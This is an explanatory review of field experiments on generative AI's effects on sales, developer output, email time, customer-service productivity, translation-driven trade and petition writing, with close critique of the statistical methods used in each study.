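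The chatbot added 27 cents compared with no help, but only 7 cents (3.7%) compared with human agents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the chatbot matched human service. That is a reasonable best guess, but the data are consistent with anything from 6% less spending than with human agents to 14% more. The chatbot and humans together beat humans alone by 11.5%, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. A retailer that already answers such questions should not expect a 16% gain. It might save on wages, but the trials did not measure that.

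Product descriptions show a similar pattern. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no descriptive text, because its Chinese suppliers mostly present goods through pictures. In the English-language part of the trial, AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose existing descriptions had fewer than 50 words and had no significant effect on the rest.

In the ad trial, the AI had to improve on titles that sellers had already filled with phrases that attract clicks. The AI had no special training in advertising and removed some of these phrases, such as "New Arrival" from a listing for sunglasses. Ads with AI titles got fewer views and clicks.

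The researchers attribute the differences between workflows mainly to what the AI replaced, since implementation quality was similar. The chatbot trial is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned the alternatives for the same task. The comparison between workflows is weaker evidence because search, advertising and customer service differ in many ways besides what the AI replaced. Products with short descriptions may also differ from those with long ones in other ways.

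### More buyers, not larger baskets

Sales per consumer equal the share of consumers who buy multiplied by the average amount buyers spend. With the chatbot, the share of buyers rose by 21.7% and average spending per buyer fell by 4.5%, which together give the 16% rise in sales (1.217 × 0.955 ≈ 1.16). The share of buyers also rose by 1.2% in the search trial and 1.3% in the trial of product descriptions. Average spending per buyer did not change significantly in any trial.

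The likely reason is that the AI removed obstacles to a purchase, such as an unanswered question or a search that missed the right product, without giving people who were already buying a reason to spend more. In the search trial, consumers with the AI version looked at 1.5% fewer products before buying. The researchers can't separate better information from persuasion or novelty. Over the following year, the return rate fell by 3.9% with AI product descriptions and by 11.4% with AI push messages, which suggests that the AI did not talk people into bad purchases. Customer ratings did not get worse in any of the trials that recorded them.

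The evidence on baskets is weaker than the evidence on purchases because it covers only people who bought something, and the AI changed who those people were. A chatbot that led hesitant shoppers to make small purchases would shrink the average basket even if nobody else spent less.

Sales rose by a larger percentage among less experienced customers, measured as those who had spent less than the median in the 30 days before a trial. The gains among the others were not significant. Grouping consumers by years since registration or by recent logins gave similar but smaller differences. Newcomers may gain more because they are worse at searching and rely more on descriptions. Part of the gap may also arise because the same gain in dollars is a larger percentage for people who spend little. The estimates also suggest larger gains for small and new sellers, but most of these differences are too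 imprecise to rely on.

### From a nine-day trial to $5 a year

The researchers estimate that the four features with positive effects add $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per consumer a year. They multiplied each effect by the number of times a year they assume a typical consumer encounters the feature. The search trial lasted nine days, so they counted its gain of 6.5 cents about 41 times, which comes to $2.63, roughly half of the total. The chatbot trial lasted two months, so they counted its gain of 27 cents six times, which comes to $1.64.

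This is a rough figure, and there are several reasons to think it too high:

- Sampling error alone puts the search gain anywhere between about $0.13 and $5.13 a year. The platform also tested search in three languages that its old translation served badly, so the gain is probably smaller in English or Spanish.
- The chatbot's gain applies to people who asked a question before buying, and many consumers may never do so.
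- The lower total uses the advantage of chatbot and humans together over humans alone. With the chatbot alone against humans, the total would fall to about $3.70.
- The sum leaves out the ad titles, where the estimate was negative.

Short trials can also overstate gains by counting purchases that consumers would otherwise have made later. If a better search leads someone to buy shoes this week instead of next month, a nine-day trial counts the whole purchase as a gain. The researchers found no significant change in what consumers bought elsewhere on the platform during the trials, but they had no data on later purchases. They also could not observe how rival shops would respond if the features became permanent.

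The $5 is revenue, not profit, so it does not reflect what the AI cost to build and run. An early version of the paper had "firm productivity" in its title, and the 2026 version has "sales productivity". The new wording is more accurate because productivity normally means output relative to labour and other inputs, which the trials did not measure. The platform chose the seven workflows partly because it expected gains from them, so the average gain across them is a poor guide to what AI would do in its warehouses or pricing.

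### GitHub Copilot at three companies

Random assignment is harder to maintain in workplaces, because employees can ask for the tool and managers can refuse to wait. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. The 2022 and 2023 version suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed, whereas later coding agents carry out whole tasks. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. The main outcome is the number of pull requests a developer completes per week.

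| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Trial | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Random assignment | Half got access | 61% got access | All got access, in random order |
| Effect of use on pull requests | +27.4% | +17.9% | +54.0% |
| Standard error | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |
| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

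The combined estimate is a 26.1% rise with a standard error of 10.3, and it stayed the same in the version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* published in *Management Science*. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. "Use" here means that a developer tried Copilot at least once, even if they later gave it up.

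The way a company releases software can make an experiment much less precise. Each trial is weighted by its precision, so the manufacturer's trial contributes 6% of the combined result despite having 60% of the developers. Its managers were reluctant to postpone the release, so all its teams got access within about six weeks, which left little time to compare teams that had access with teams that didn't.

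Low uptake was the problem at Microsoft. The company told developers about Copilot by email, and only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. By then ChatGPT had made AI tools well known, and developers in the control group were asking for access. Microsoft gave it to them that April, so the trial ended soon after a substantial difference in use had emerged between the groups. Accenture held training sessions and asked managers to encourage use, and more than 60% of those with access adopted the tool, but its trial had only a few hundred developers.

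In their published appendix, Cui and colleagues report the effect of access at Microsoft and Accenture before the control groups received access. The estimated increase in pull requests was 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. At Microsoft in the same weeks, the estimated effect was 3.9% for access and 22.2% for use. The ratio of the two implies that uptake differed between the groups by only about 18 percentage points on average.

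Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks in which the groups differed more in their use of Copilot. This is sensible because weeks with similar use provide little information about the tool's effect. Without the weights, however, the combined estimate falls to 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is not significant. Nobody had committed to a method in advance. According to *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, the trials were entered in the public registry on 7 October 2024, after they had ended.

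The main result also leaves out an earlier trial at Accenture. The company abandoned it in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants, and Microsoft did not keep full records of who used Copilot. With the gaps filled by assumption, the trial gives an estimated 39% fall in pull requests, but the standard error is 37 percentage points, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell us much. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%.

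Because the companies had offered Copilot by lottery, Cui and colleagues could compare the lottery estimates with those from a method that relies on developers' own choices. They ran an ordinary two-way fixed effects regression on when each developer started using Copilot. It gave a rise of 7.6% at Microsoft, compared with 27.4% from the lottery, and 52.7% at Accenture, compared with 17.9%. The regression also appeared five times as precise as the lottery at Microsoft, which could give a researcher false confidence. The lottery estimates are too noisy to show how large the regression's error is, and part of the gap may be real, since they measure the effect on developers who took up the tool because the company offered it.

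Newer and more junior developers seem to have gained most. At Microsoft, the only company with data on tenure and seniority, output rose by 27% to 39% among developers with shorter service, depending on the measure, and by 8% to 13% among the rest. These differences are not statistically significant. The effect of access to Copilot differs significantly between the two groups, but newer staff were also more likely to try it, so that difference reflects both uptake and benefit.

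Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output. Accenture's developers change clients' live systems, and each change passes several reviews, so before the trial they averaged only 0.13 pull requests a week. A 17.9% rise is therefore one extra pull request every 43 weeks. At Microsoft, where the average was 0.86, the estimated gain is one every four weeks. Quality is even harder to measure. Microsoft's reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, developers compiled their code nearly twice as often, but the build success rate fell by 17%, which may mean they were accepting suggestions and checking afterwards whether they worked.

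### Scarce licences at 66 firms

Limited supply can make random assignment easier to justify. When Microsoft introduced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into its email, meeting and document programs, each firm could buy at most 300 licences. Microsoft recruited firms that agreed to allocate at least 50 of these at random among at least twice as many workers. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. The firms agreed to keep the groups separate for six months. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which reviewed the paper for privacy but left the results to them.

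The firms joined at different dates between September 2023 and October 2024, but each worker with a licence has a control group at the same firm with the same starting date. The different dates therefore do not create the forbidden comparisons of a staggered rollout.

Workers had spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and regular use (in at least half of the weeks) cut it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. The 3.6-hour estimate is calculated by attributing the whole effect to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. Over 90% of workers with a licence used the tool at least once, so if any use at all is counted, the effect of use is barely larger than the effect of access.

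These hours come from software logs, which start counting when a worker opens an email and stop after 15 minutes without another. Some of the saving may therefore be time spent reading AI summaries elsewhere, which the logs would not record as email. Regular users also gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but Dillon and colleagues define this as blocks of at least half an hour without email, so the gain largely reflects the same drop in email time. Workers with a licence did not complete significantly more documents. The trial did not directly measure how much or how well people worked.

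Time in meetings did not change either, even though workers used Copilot most often in Teams, the program for meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their inbox on their own, but need colleagues to agree to shorter or fewer meetings. To test this, they compared workers who had more colleagues with a licence with those who had fewer, and found no significant difference. The test was weak because licences were scarce, which was also why they were assigned by lottery. The median worker had one close colleague with Copilot, and even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The trial therefore could not show what happens when a whole team gets the tool.

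## Customer service: access given agent by agent

The firms that tested Microsoft 365 Copilot handed out scarce licences by lottery. In 2020 a large American software company also had limited access to an AI assistant for its support staff, but managers' choices and the training schedule determined who got it first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their study of that rollout in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Some forecasts of AI's economic effects use its main result, a 15% rise in productivity.

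The company sells business software. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, use chat to answer technical questions from small business owners in the United States. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and each customer goes to whichever agent is free. A separate AI company built the assistant by training a GPT model on past chats, after marking which ones the best agents had handled. The assistant shows the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent may use, edit or ignore. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got access to the assistant.

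### What set the order

Agents had to attend a three-hour online session before they could use the assistant. Only two employees of the AI company ran these sessions, alongside their ordinary jobs, in small groups scheduled for several time zones. The software company had also capped its spending, so onboarding stopped once the number of agents reached the limit in the contract. Managers chose who went to which session and spread each team across several sessions to avoid leaving customers waiting. In October 2020 about 5% of the active agents in an average team had access, and by January 2021 about 70% did. In those months, agents with and without the assistant were doing the same job in the same team.

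Choosing agents by training slots, time zones and the need to cover the chat queue is close to arbitrary, because these have little to do with whether an agent's results were about to improve. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues learned the managers' reasons from interviews with staff at the AI company, and the choice of agents was not random. Agents who later got access were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, and handling 147 chats a month, against 83. The regression removes lasting differences like these, but it would not remove the effect of managers preferring agents who were already improving.

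When an agent with a licence left, the company gave the licence to someone else, often a new recruit. At least 296 of the 1,636 agents with access have no record from before they got it, so the main regression can't measure how much they gained from access and uses them only as a comparison for other agents.

### How large the gain was

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a two-way fixed effects regression on monthly data:

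issues resolved per hour = agent constant + month constant + tenure constant + β × access + error

The tenure constants, one for each month an agent has spent in the job, are included because new agents improve quickly even without AI. With constants only for calendar months and locations, β is 0.47 issues an hour. Adding the agent constants lowers it to 0.37, and adding the tenure constants lowers it to 0.30, which is 15% of the average before access (1.97). The event study shows a jump in the first month of access, a slightly larger effect in the second and little change in the next few months.

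Most of the gain was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, which would let an agent who handles one chat at a time fit in about 9% more. Chats per hour rose by 15%, so agents must also have handled more chats at once. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points and customer satisfaction barely changed, but neither change was statistically significant.

The subcontractors who employed many of the agents did not always record whether a chat solved the problem, so the 15% estimate rests on only 2,163 of the 5,172 agents. It also gives every agent equal weight in each month, however few chats they handled. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the data by the number of chats, the estimated effect, β, fell from 0.30 to 0.25, or from 14% to 10% of the average in each version of the data. The 10% figure is the better guide to how much more work the company got done.

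They also tried other methods, which give a wide range of answers:

| Method | Extra issues resolved per hour | Standard error | Rise from 1.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way regression (main result) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 15% |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.06 | 25% |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.09 | 26% |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 0.07 | 29% |
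| Team's start date as instrument | 0.55 | 0.09 | 28% |
| Agents in the randomised pilot | 0.20 | 0.09 | 10% |

The middle four rows use methods that avoid forbidden comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results similar to the main one. The results all show that the assistant helped, but the difference between an 11% gain and a 29% gain would matter to a firm deciding what to pay for licences. A two-way regression understates effects that grow with practice, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the effect levelled off after two months. Two of the methods could also cover only five months before access, partly because call centre agents come and go constantly. The 15% estimate is towards the low end of the range.

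Managers may have picked particular agents, so the instrument replaces each agent's own start date with the date the first member of the agent's team got access, which depends less on any one person's results. The estimate rises to 0.55 because the share of chats resolved goes up by 7.4 points, against 1.3 in the main regression, while the effects on chat length and chats per hour barely change. The assistant may have improved quality more than the main result suggests, or the teams that started early may have been getting better at solving problems for other reasons.

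In an August 2020 pilot, the company randomly gave access to roughly half of about 50 agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not find out who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents they could identify as having access with everyone who did not have it yet. This comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

### Newer and weaker agents gained most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over the three months before access, and also grouped them by time in the job. The gains are in extra issues resolved per hour:

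| Skill before access | Gain | Time in the job at access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Top fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The gain was about 30% for newer and less skilled agents, and 36% for the least skilled fifth. The best agents resolved no more issues than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passes on the best agents' habits, so those agents learn little from it. It may also distract them, or lead them to send an adequate suggestion when they could have written something better.

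Two features of the method could exaggerate the pattern. Ranking agents by recent results puts some good agents who had a bad spell in the lowest fifth, and they would have recovered anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting average output for weak, middling and strong agents around the date of access. All three lines rise, whereas recovery alone would have made them converge. However, the plot does not adjust for ordinary improvement with experience, which could hide some convergence. The estimates by time in the job have a bigger problem because their regression omits the tenure constants. New agents improve with practice even without AI, so some of the 0.71 is probably ordinary learning.

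A comparison of learning curves is more convincing. Agents in every group started out resolving about 1.8 issues an hour. Those who never got the assistant took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months. A third group, who got it in their fifth month, improved at about the same rate as the agents without it until then, and much faster afterwards.

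The assistant shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, such as payroll and passwords, and by 14% for moderately rare ones. Agents already know the answers to common questions, and the model had few examples to learn from for the rarest ones.

### Customers and staff turnover

Customers were more polite to agents with access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of each customer's messages from −1 to 1, and access raised the average score by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, from about 0.14. Requests to speak to a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% of chats. But customers were no more likely to say they would recommend the agent.

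The evidence on staff turnover is weaker. Agents with access were 8.7 percentage points less likely to leave in a given month, with the clearest reductions among newer staff. But an agent leaves only once, so the regression can't compare agents with their own past. It compares agents who have the assistant with others of the same tenure who don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the result is too large if managers gave access to people they expected to stay. Average turnover in these data is 29% a month, whereas industry estimates for call centres are about 60% a year, so the measure may count some people as leavers who had only stopped handling chats.

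### Learning or leaning on the tool

If agents have learned from the AI's suggestions rather than only copying them, they should stay faster when the suggestions stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestion jumped from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Outages suit this test because agents can't choose when they happen.

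Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during outages of the AI assistant with the same agents' chats from before they had access. Agents who had used the assistant for only a few weeks were not clearly faster than before, but six, seven and nine weeks after access, agents' outage chats were 8 to 9 minutes shorter. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month improved, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no consistent gain. The researchers conclude that agents learned lasting skills, and learned more if they tried the suggestions.

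The data are too erratic to carry that conclusion on their own:

- With the assistant working, chats were only 3 to 5 minutes shorter. Learning cannot easily explain why agents would save twice as much time without the tool as with it. Outages probably coincided with different kinds of chat, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge.
- The gain doesn't build steadily. It is close to zero in the fifth week, and by the twelfth it is 2 minutes, with a standard error of 3.
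- Chats were already getting shorter before access. Between ten and four weeks beforehand they were 1 to 2 minutes longer than in the last week, and for agents who later followed the suggestions closely the difference was 2 to 4 minutes. Some of the later improvement may simply continue that trend.
- Agents decided for themselves how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who did may have been keener to learn in any case.

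Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the weakest and strongest agents wrote more alike after getting the assistant, but agents who only copied its suggestions would produce the same result. A company could run a much better test by switching the assistant off for a random group of experienced users. Until someone does, the outages suggest that agents learned something but don't show how much.

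### What the study leaves open

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not designed to show how AI affects wages or total employment. They had no data on pay, on how many agents the company wanted, or on the skills of the people it hired. They roughly calculate that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. Whether it would cut staff depends on how customers respond, since people who now avoid support because of long waits might use it more.

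Pay could also rise or fall. Managers thought the assistant had probably raised bonuses, which made up an estimated 20 to 40% of an agent's income, but they said companies usually make the targets harder once too many agents reach them. A longer-term problem is that the assistant is trained on the best agents' chats, and those agents came to follow its suggestions as readily as everyone else. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions will have less to learn from.

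The research covered one tool, one company and one occupation, and the product changed little during the study. Where the right answers change quickly, an assistant trained on old chats might give outdated advice.

### Alibaba's trial with new agents

Alibaba assigned its AI assistant at random, so managers did not choose which agents got it. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 agents on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job, for four weeks in January and February 2024. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution.

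Access shortened the time to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the whole chat by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds on average, while the whole chat took nearly eight minutes, and the assistant was not involved in much of it. The effects of use were larger, at 27.6% and 4.1%. The 4.1% reduction is still only about half the 8.5% at the software company, where chats were long and difficult diagnosis took up much of the time.

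Ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which they did after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant did not change what agents had the authority to offer, so it could help an agent explain a refund rule more quickly and politely but not change the rule. Similarly, at the software company, the tone of chats improved much more clearly than the share of problems solved.

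Access to Alibaba's assistant also lowered ratings for the top fifth of agents by 0.28 points, but raised them for the lowest fifth by 0.81. Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to interrupted work. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent more time away from each customer and took longer to reply.

The size of these effects looks doubtful. Among agents with access in the lowest fifth, average ratings rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost the same as the estimated effect. The estimate therefore appears to attribute almost all of the rise to access. But Ni and colleagues grouped agents by their ratings just before the trial, so some of the lowest fifth should have recovered without any help. The same problem could exaggerate the fall at the top. Repeat contacts are a better check because they did not determine the groups. Among the top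 fifth they rose by 0.9 percentage points, a small but significant decline in quality in the same direction as at the software company.

### Random start dates for 138 chat agents

In a *Management Science* paper, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied a staged rollout in which all the agents eventually got AI suggestions, but on different dates. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, they followed 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. Agents with the suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages, and a language model rated their messages as more empathetic and more informative.

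If access dates were random, agents who got access early should be similar to those who got it late. The supplement, *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, tests whether an agent's tenure, workload, speed or type of shift predicted the date of access, and reports no significant relationship. But with only 138 agents, the test could miss sizeable differences. Agents who worked only on chat got access about 29 days earlier than those who also worked in other channels, with a standard error of 17 days.

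Every agent had access by the end, so the only controls are agents still waiting for it. A method that does not use agents who already had access as controls gave results consistent with the two-way regression. The effects were immediate and stayed steady, perhaps because the tool was simple and its maker did not update the model during the study.

Newer agents again gained more. Zhang and Narayandas estimate a 70% cut in reply time for a hypothetical agent on their first day, but few agents are that new. When they split agents at the median tenure of 190 days, the effect on reply time was about a third larger in the newer half.

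Customers' reactions depended on why they had written. Their mood improved when they wanted to cancel a subscription and the agent could offer an alternative. It barely improved when they were complaining again about a problem such as repeated delivery failures, which a kinder message can't fix. If a chatbot had already failed to help them, a very fast reply from the human agent could backfire, because customers suspected they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their mood in those cases.

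In all these rollouts, a person still answered the customer in the end. The online retailer's trial did compare human agents with a chatbot that answers customers itself, but only on questions asked before a purchase, not on faults or refunds.

### AI feedback for trainers

Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied an AI tool at a large European financial firm that was used by trainers, not by the agents themselves. The tool analyses recordings of phone calls and sends reports to the trainers who coach agents, typically every two weeks. Previously, a trainer picked three calls per agent to discuss. The tool covers every call and records its topic, how long the agent put the customer on hold and whether the agent used filler words. It sorts calls into categories that the firm defined and does not generate text.

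The firm had five teams, each with its own trainer. Two teams started in May 2023, two in July, and the fifth in November. The firm said it set the order with no particular purpose in mind. Agents had to take the training.

Fouarge and colleagues had data on 147 agents and about 188,000 calls. Their preferred estimate is that the new training shortened calls by about 60 seconds, or 9%, close to the software company's figure of 8.5%. Agents with less than about four months in the job improved by 17%, and the others by 7%. New agents put customers on hold less often or for less time, which suggests they had to look up fewer answers. Longer-serving agents used fewer filler words and hedges such as "maybe". Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, but customers rated only 7% of calls and the result is significant only at the 10% level.

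The estimate depends on which agents serve as controls. The fifth team included many veterans who did not take the standard training and were unlikely to improve as quickly as newcomers. Adjusting for tenure lowers the estimated reduction from 92 seconds to 60, and the result is similar when Fouarge and colleagues leave out the veterans. It is also similar when they compare the May teams only with the July teams, which worked at a distant site, so it is unlikely that agents in the control team distorted the estimate by picking up habits from trained colleagues.

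The greater weakness is that the firm assigned whole teams, and there were only five. Fouarge and colleagues cluster their standard errors by agent, as if the firm had assigned 147 people separately. The true margin of error is almost certainly wider than the published margin, so the study is much weaker evidence than one would expect from 188,000 calls. Its results do agree with those from the other centres.

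### A trial of sales and support staff

A larger trial may provide more evidence about learning and customers. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered study of a large technology firm that gave randomly chosen sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and makes suggestions. The firm, which has thousands of employees and thousands of business customers, ran the trial over several quarters in 2024 and 2025 before giving the tools to everyone.

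The firm also assigned customers at random. Each customer deals only with staff who have the tools or only with staff who don't, so Bloom and Moore can test whether AI makes customers happier, brings them back or helps their own businesses. They also plan to separate any rise in average performance due to workers improving from any rise due to less productive workers leaving.

The registry lists the study as ongoing until the end of 2026, with no results so far. The registration came in May 2026, after the trial period, and two of the listed outcomes repeat analyses the firm had already run. The firm's analysts also run the researchers' code and give them only aggregate results. The registration therefore offers less protection against selective reporting than one filed before the trial began.

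## Features released country by country: translation, petitions and search

The software company and Alibaba could give an assistant to some agents and not others, but features for the public often launch for a whole country or language on a single day. Researchers may then have data on millions of users but only a handful of countries to compare, and they often can't see which country a user is in.

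### eBay's translation of listings

In 2014 eBay replaced the outside translation software on its marketplace with its own machine translation system, one language at a time. For buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America, the system translated the titles of American listings into Spanish. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu compared American sellers' exports to those countries with their exports to other countries, before and after the change. They estimate that the new system raised exports by 10.9%, compared with 17.5% in their earlier working paper.

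Because the sellers on every route are American, the comparison cancels out anything that affected American sellers in general, such as a change in eBay's fees. It does not cancel out a rise in Latin American demand. However, the gains were larger for listings with long titles, for less standardised products and for inexperienced buyers. Better translation would favour long titles, but there is no obvious reason why a general rise in demand would.

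The 10.9% measures the effect of improving eBay's existing translation service. It may also overstate the gain in total trade. If a Mexican buyer chose an American phone case over a Mexican one because its title was now clear, the study counts the whole sale as a gain.

### A petition tool that reached Australia late

The petition website Change.org added an AI writing tool in 2023. The user describes a cause in a few words, and a model from OpenAI drafts the petition. The company launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October, and in Australia in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that two employees attributed the delay to internal logistics. That reason is unrelated to how Australian petitions were doing, which makes the delay useful to researchers.

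Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and used about 360,000 English-language ones from the four countries for the main comparison. They compared the 11 weeks when only Australia lacked the tool with the 65 weeks from January 2022 to March 2023.

| | Before the tool | Effect of access | p-value, errors clustered by month | p-value, errors clustered by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
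| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Share with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | 0.001 | 0.07 |

(A p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

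Petitions also became more alike. Corpus and colleagues used another OpenAI model to turn each petition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the similarity of every pair from the same week and country. The average similarity rose by 23%.

The researchers' detection method classified 68% of petitions in the three countries as AI-written by the last week of the comparison, and 28% in Australia. It wrongly flagged about 9% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but many Australians were evidently using AI from elsewhere. The study therefore measures the effect of access to a built-in tool when people can already paste in a draft from a chatbot.

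### Better text, no more support

The text did improve by ordinary standards. Fourteen graduate students who were not involved in the causes rated 417 petitions, and the average score for writing quality rose from 2.7 out of 5 before the launch to 3.4 after it. Persuasiveness rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Before the tool, longer petitions with a more varied vocabulary had attracted more comments. With the tool, petitions became more like those earlier successful ones but did no better. Length had probably been a sign of a committed author, and the tool made petitions longer without making their authors more committed.

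Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who put less work into a petition may feel less attached to it and share it less. That would matter a great deal because most signatures come from people the author or the author's friends contacted elsewhere. The researchers also consider that readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, and that the drafts may lack local detail. They can't separate these explanations because they have no data on sharing or on what readers thought.

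Another possibility is that the tool attracted less able or less serious authors, which would hide a benefit to everyone else. There was no visible influx, as the number of people writing petitions stayed in line with a forecast based on earlier seasons and on countries without the tool. The tool also changed how the same people wrote. Corpus and colleagues looked at 4,611 people in the three countries who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. Among those who got the tool in between, the second petition was 39% longer than the first, compared with 6% for people who wrote both petitions before the tool existed.

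This check gives much weaker evidence about outcomes. Among people who got the tool between their two petitions, the share of petitions with an early comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, and the odds of getting a comment fell by 25%. Corpus and colleagues call this drop statistically significant and contrast it with the nonsignificant drop among people who never had the tool. But the odds in that group still fell by 17.5%, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Second petitions did worse in every group. The check also has no Australian comparison, so it can't separate the tool's effect from other changes between 2022 and 2024.

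### The missing half-year

From April to September 2023, Change.org tested versions of the tool on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada. Corpus and colleagues don't know which users had it or how many. The estimated effects on the text also fluctuated in those weeks while the company tried different instructions for the model. The researchers therefore left all 26 weeks out of the main estimates.

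Excluding the test is the right choice, since including it would mix users who had the tool with users who didn't. But this leaves a gap of half a year between the two periods, and nobody can check whether parallel trends held across it. To see whether the design produces false effects, Corpus and colleagues applied it to earlier data, with an invented launch in October 2022 and an invented 26-week test before it. They found no significant effect on text or outcomes.

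The estimate again depends on the baseline. When Corpus and colleagues compare each week with the last week before testing, the share of petitions with an early comment is about 5 percentage points lower in most weeks with the tool. When they compare it with the average of all 65 earlier weeks, the share is 2.5 points lower. The longer average is the safer baseline, because the last week before testing may not have been typical. It came at the end of a month in which a campaign against an oil project had gone viral on the site.

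### Four countries

The eleven weeks of data cover 42,111 petitions but only four countries, and only Australia lacked the tool. Following earlier research on online platforms, Corpus and colleagues clustered their standard errors by month, which allows for events that affect several countries in the same month. However, the regression already has a constant for each week, which removes anything that affects all four countries equally. A lasting change in one country, such as in how Australians come across petitions on social media, is a greater danger. It would push the estimate in the same direction in October, November and December, and clustering by month would treat those months as three independent pieces of evidence.

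Clustering by country deals with that problem in principle, and the fall in signatures then goes from highly significant to not significant (p = 0.07). But four clusters are too few for the method to work well. Corpus and colleagues warn that with so few clusters it tends to find effects that don't exist, so even that p-value is probably too low. A test based on chance assignment would not help either, because with one waiting country out of four, even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in four.

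They also tried synthetic control, comparing each country that had the tool with a weighted mixture of Australia, New Zealand and India. The results were similar. But New Zealand and India had been unsuitable for the main comparison because their earlier trends differed, and it is hard to get a close match by mixing only three countries.

The effects on the text were large and sudden, and they don't depend on any of these calculations. Before the launch, fewer than 1% of petition titles contained the word "implement". The share rose to between 4 and 5% in the first three countries in October and made the same jump in Australia around December, when Australia got the tool. It is hard to think of another event that would have followed the same schedule.

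The effects on outcomes are small compared with the usual variation between countries, so the second start date doesn't help much. With standard errors clustered by country, the 95% interval for early comments runs from a fall of 8.3 points to a rise of 3.3. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study doesn't establish that the tool did harm. One version of the analysis, which adjusts for differences between writers, shows no clear change.

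### Google's AI Overviews and Wikipedia

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine places above its usual list of links. Google began testing them on part of its American traffic on 22 March 2024 and opened them to all American users on 15 May. It added India, Mexico, Japan, Indonesia, Brazil and Britain on 15 August, and more than 100 other countries and territories in October. Website owners fear that people who read the summary won't click on the links, while Google argues that the summaries lead people to useful pages.

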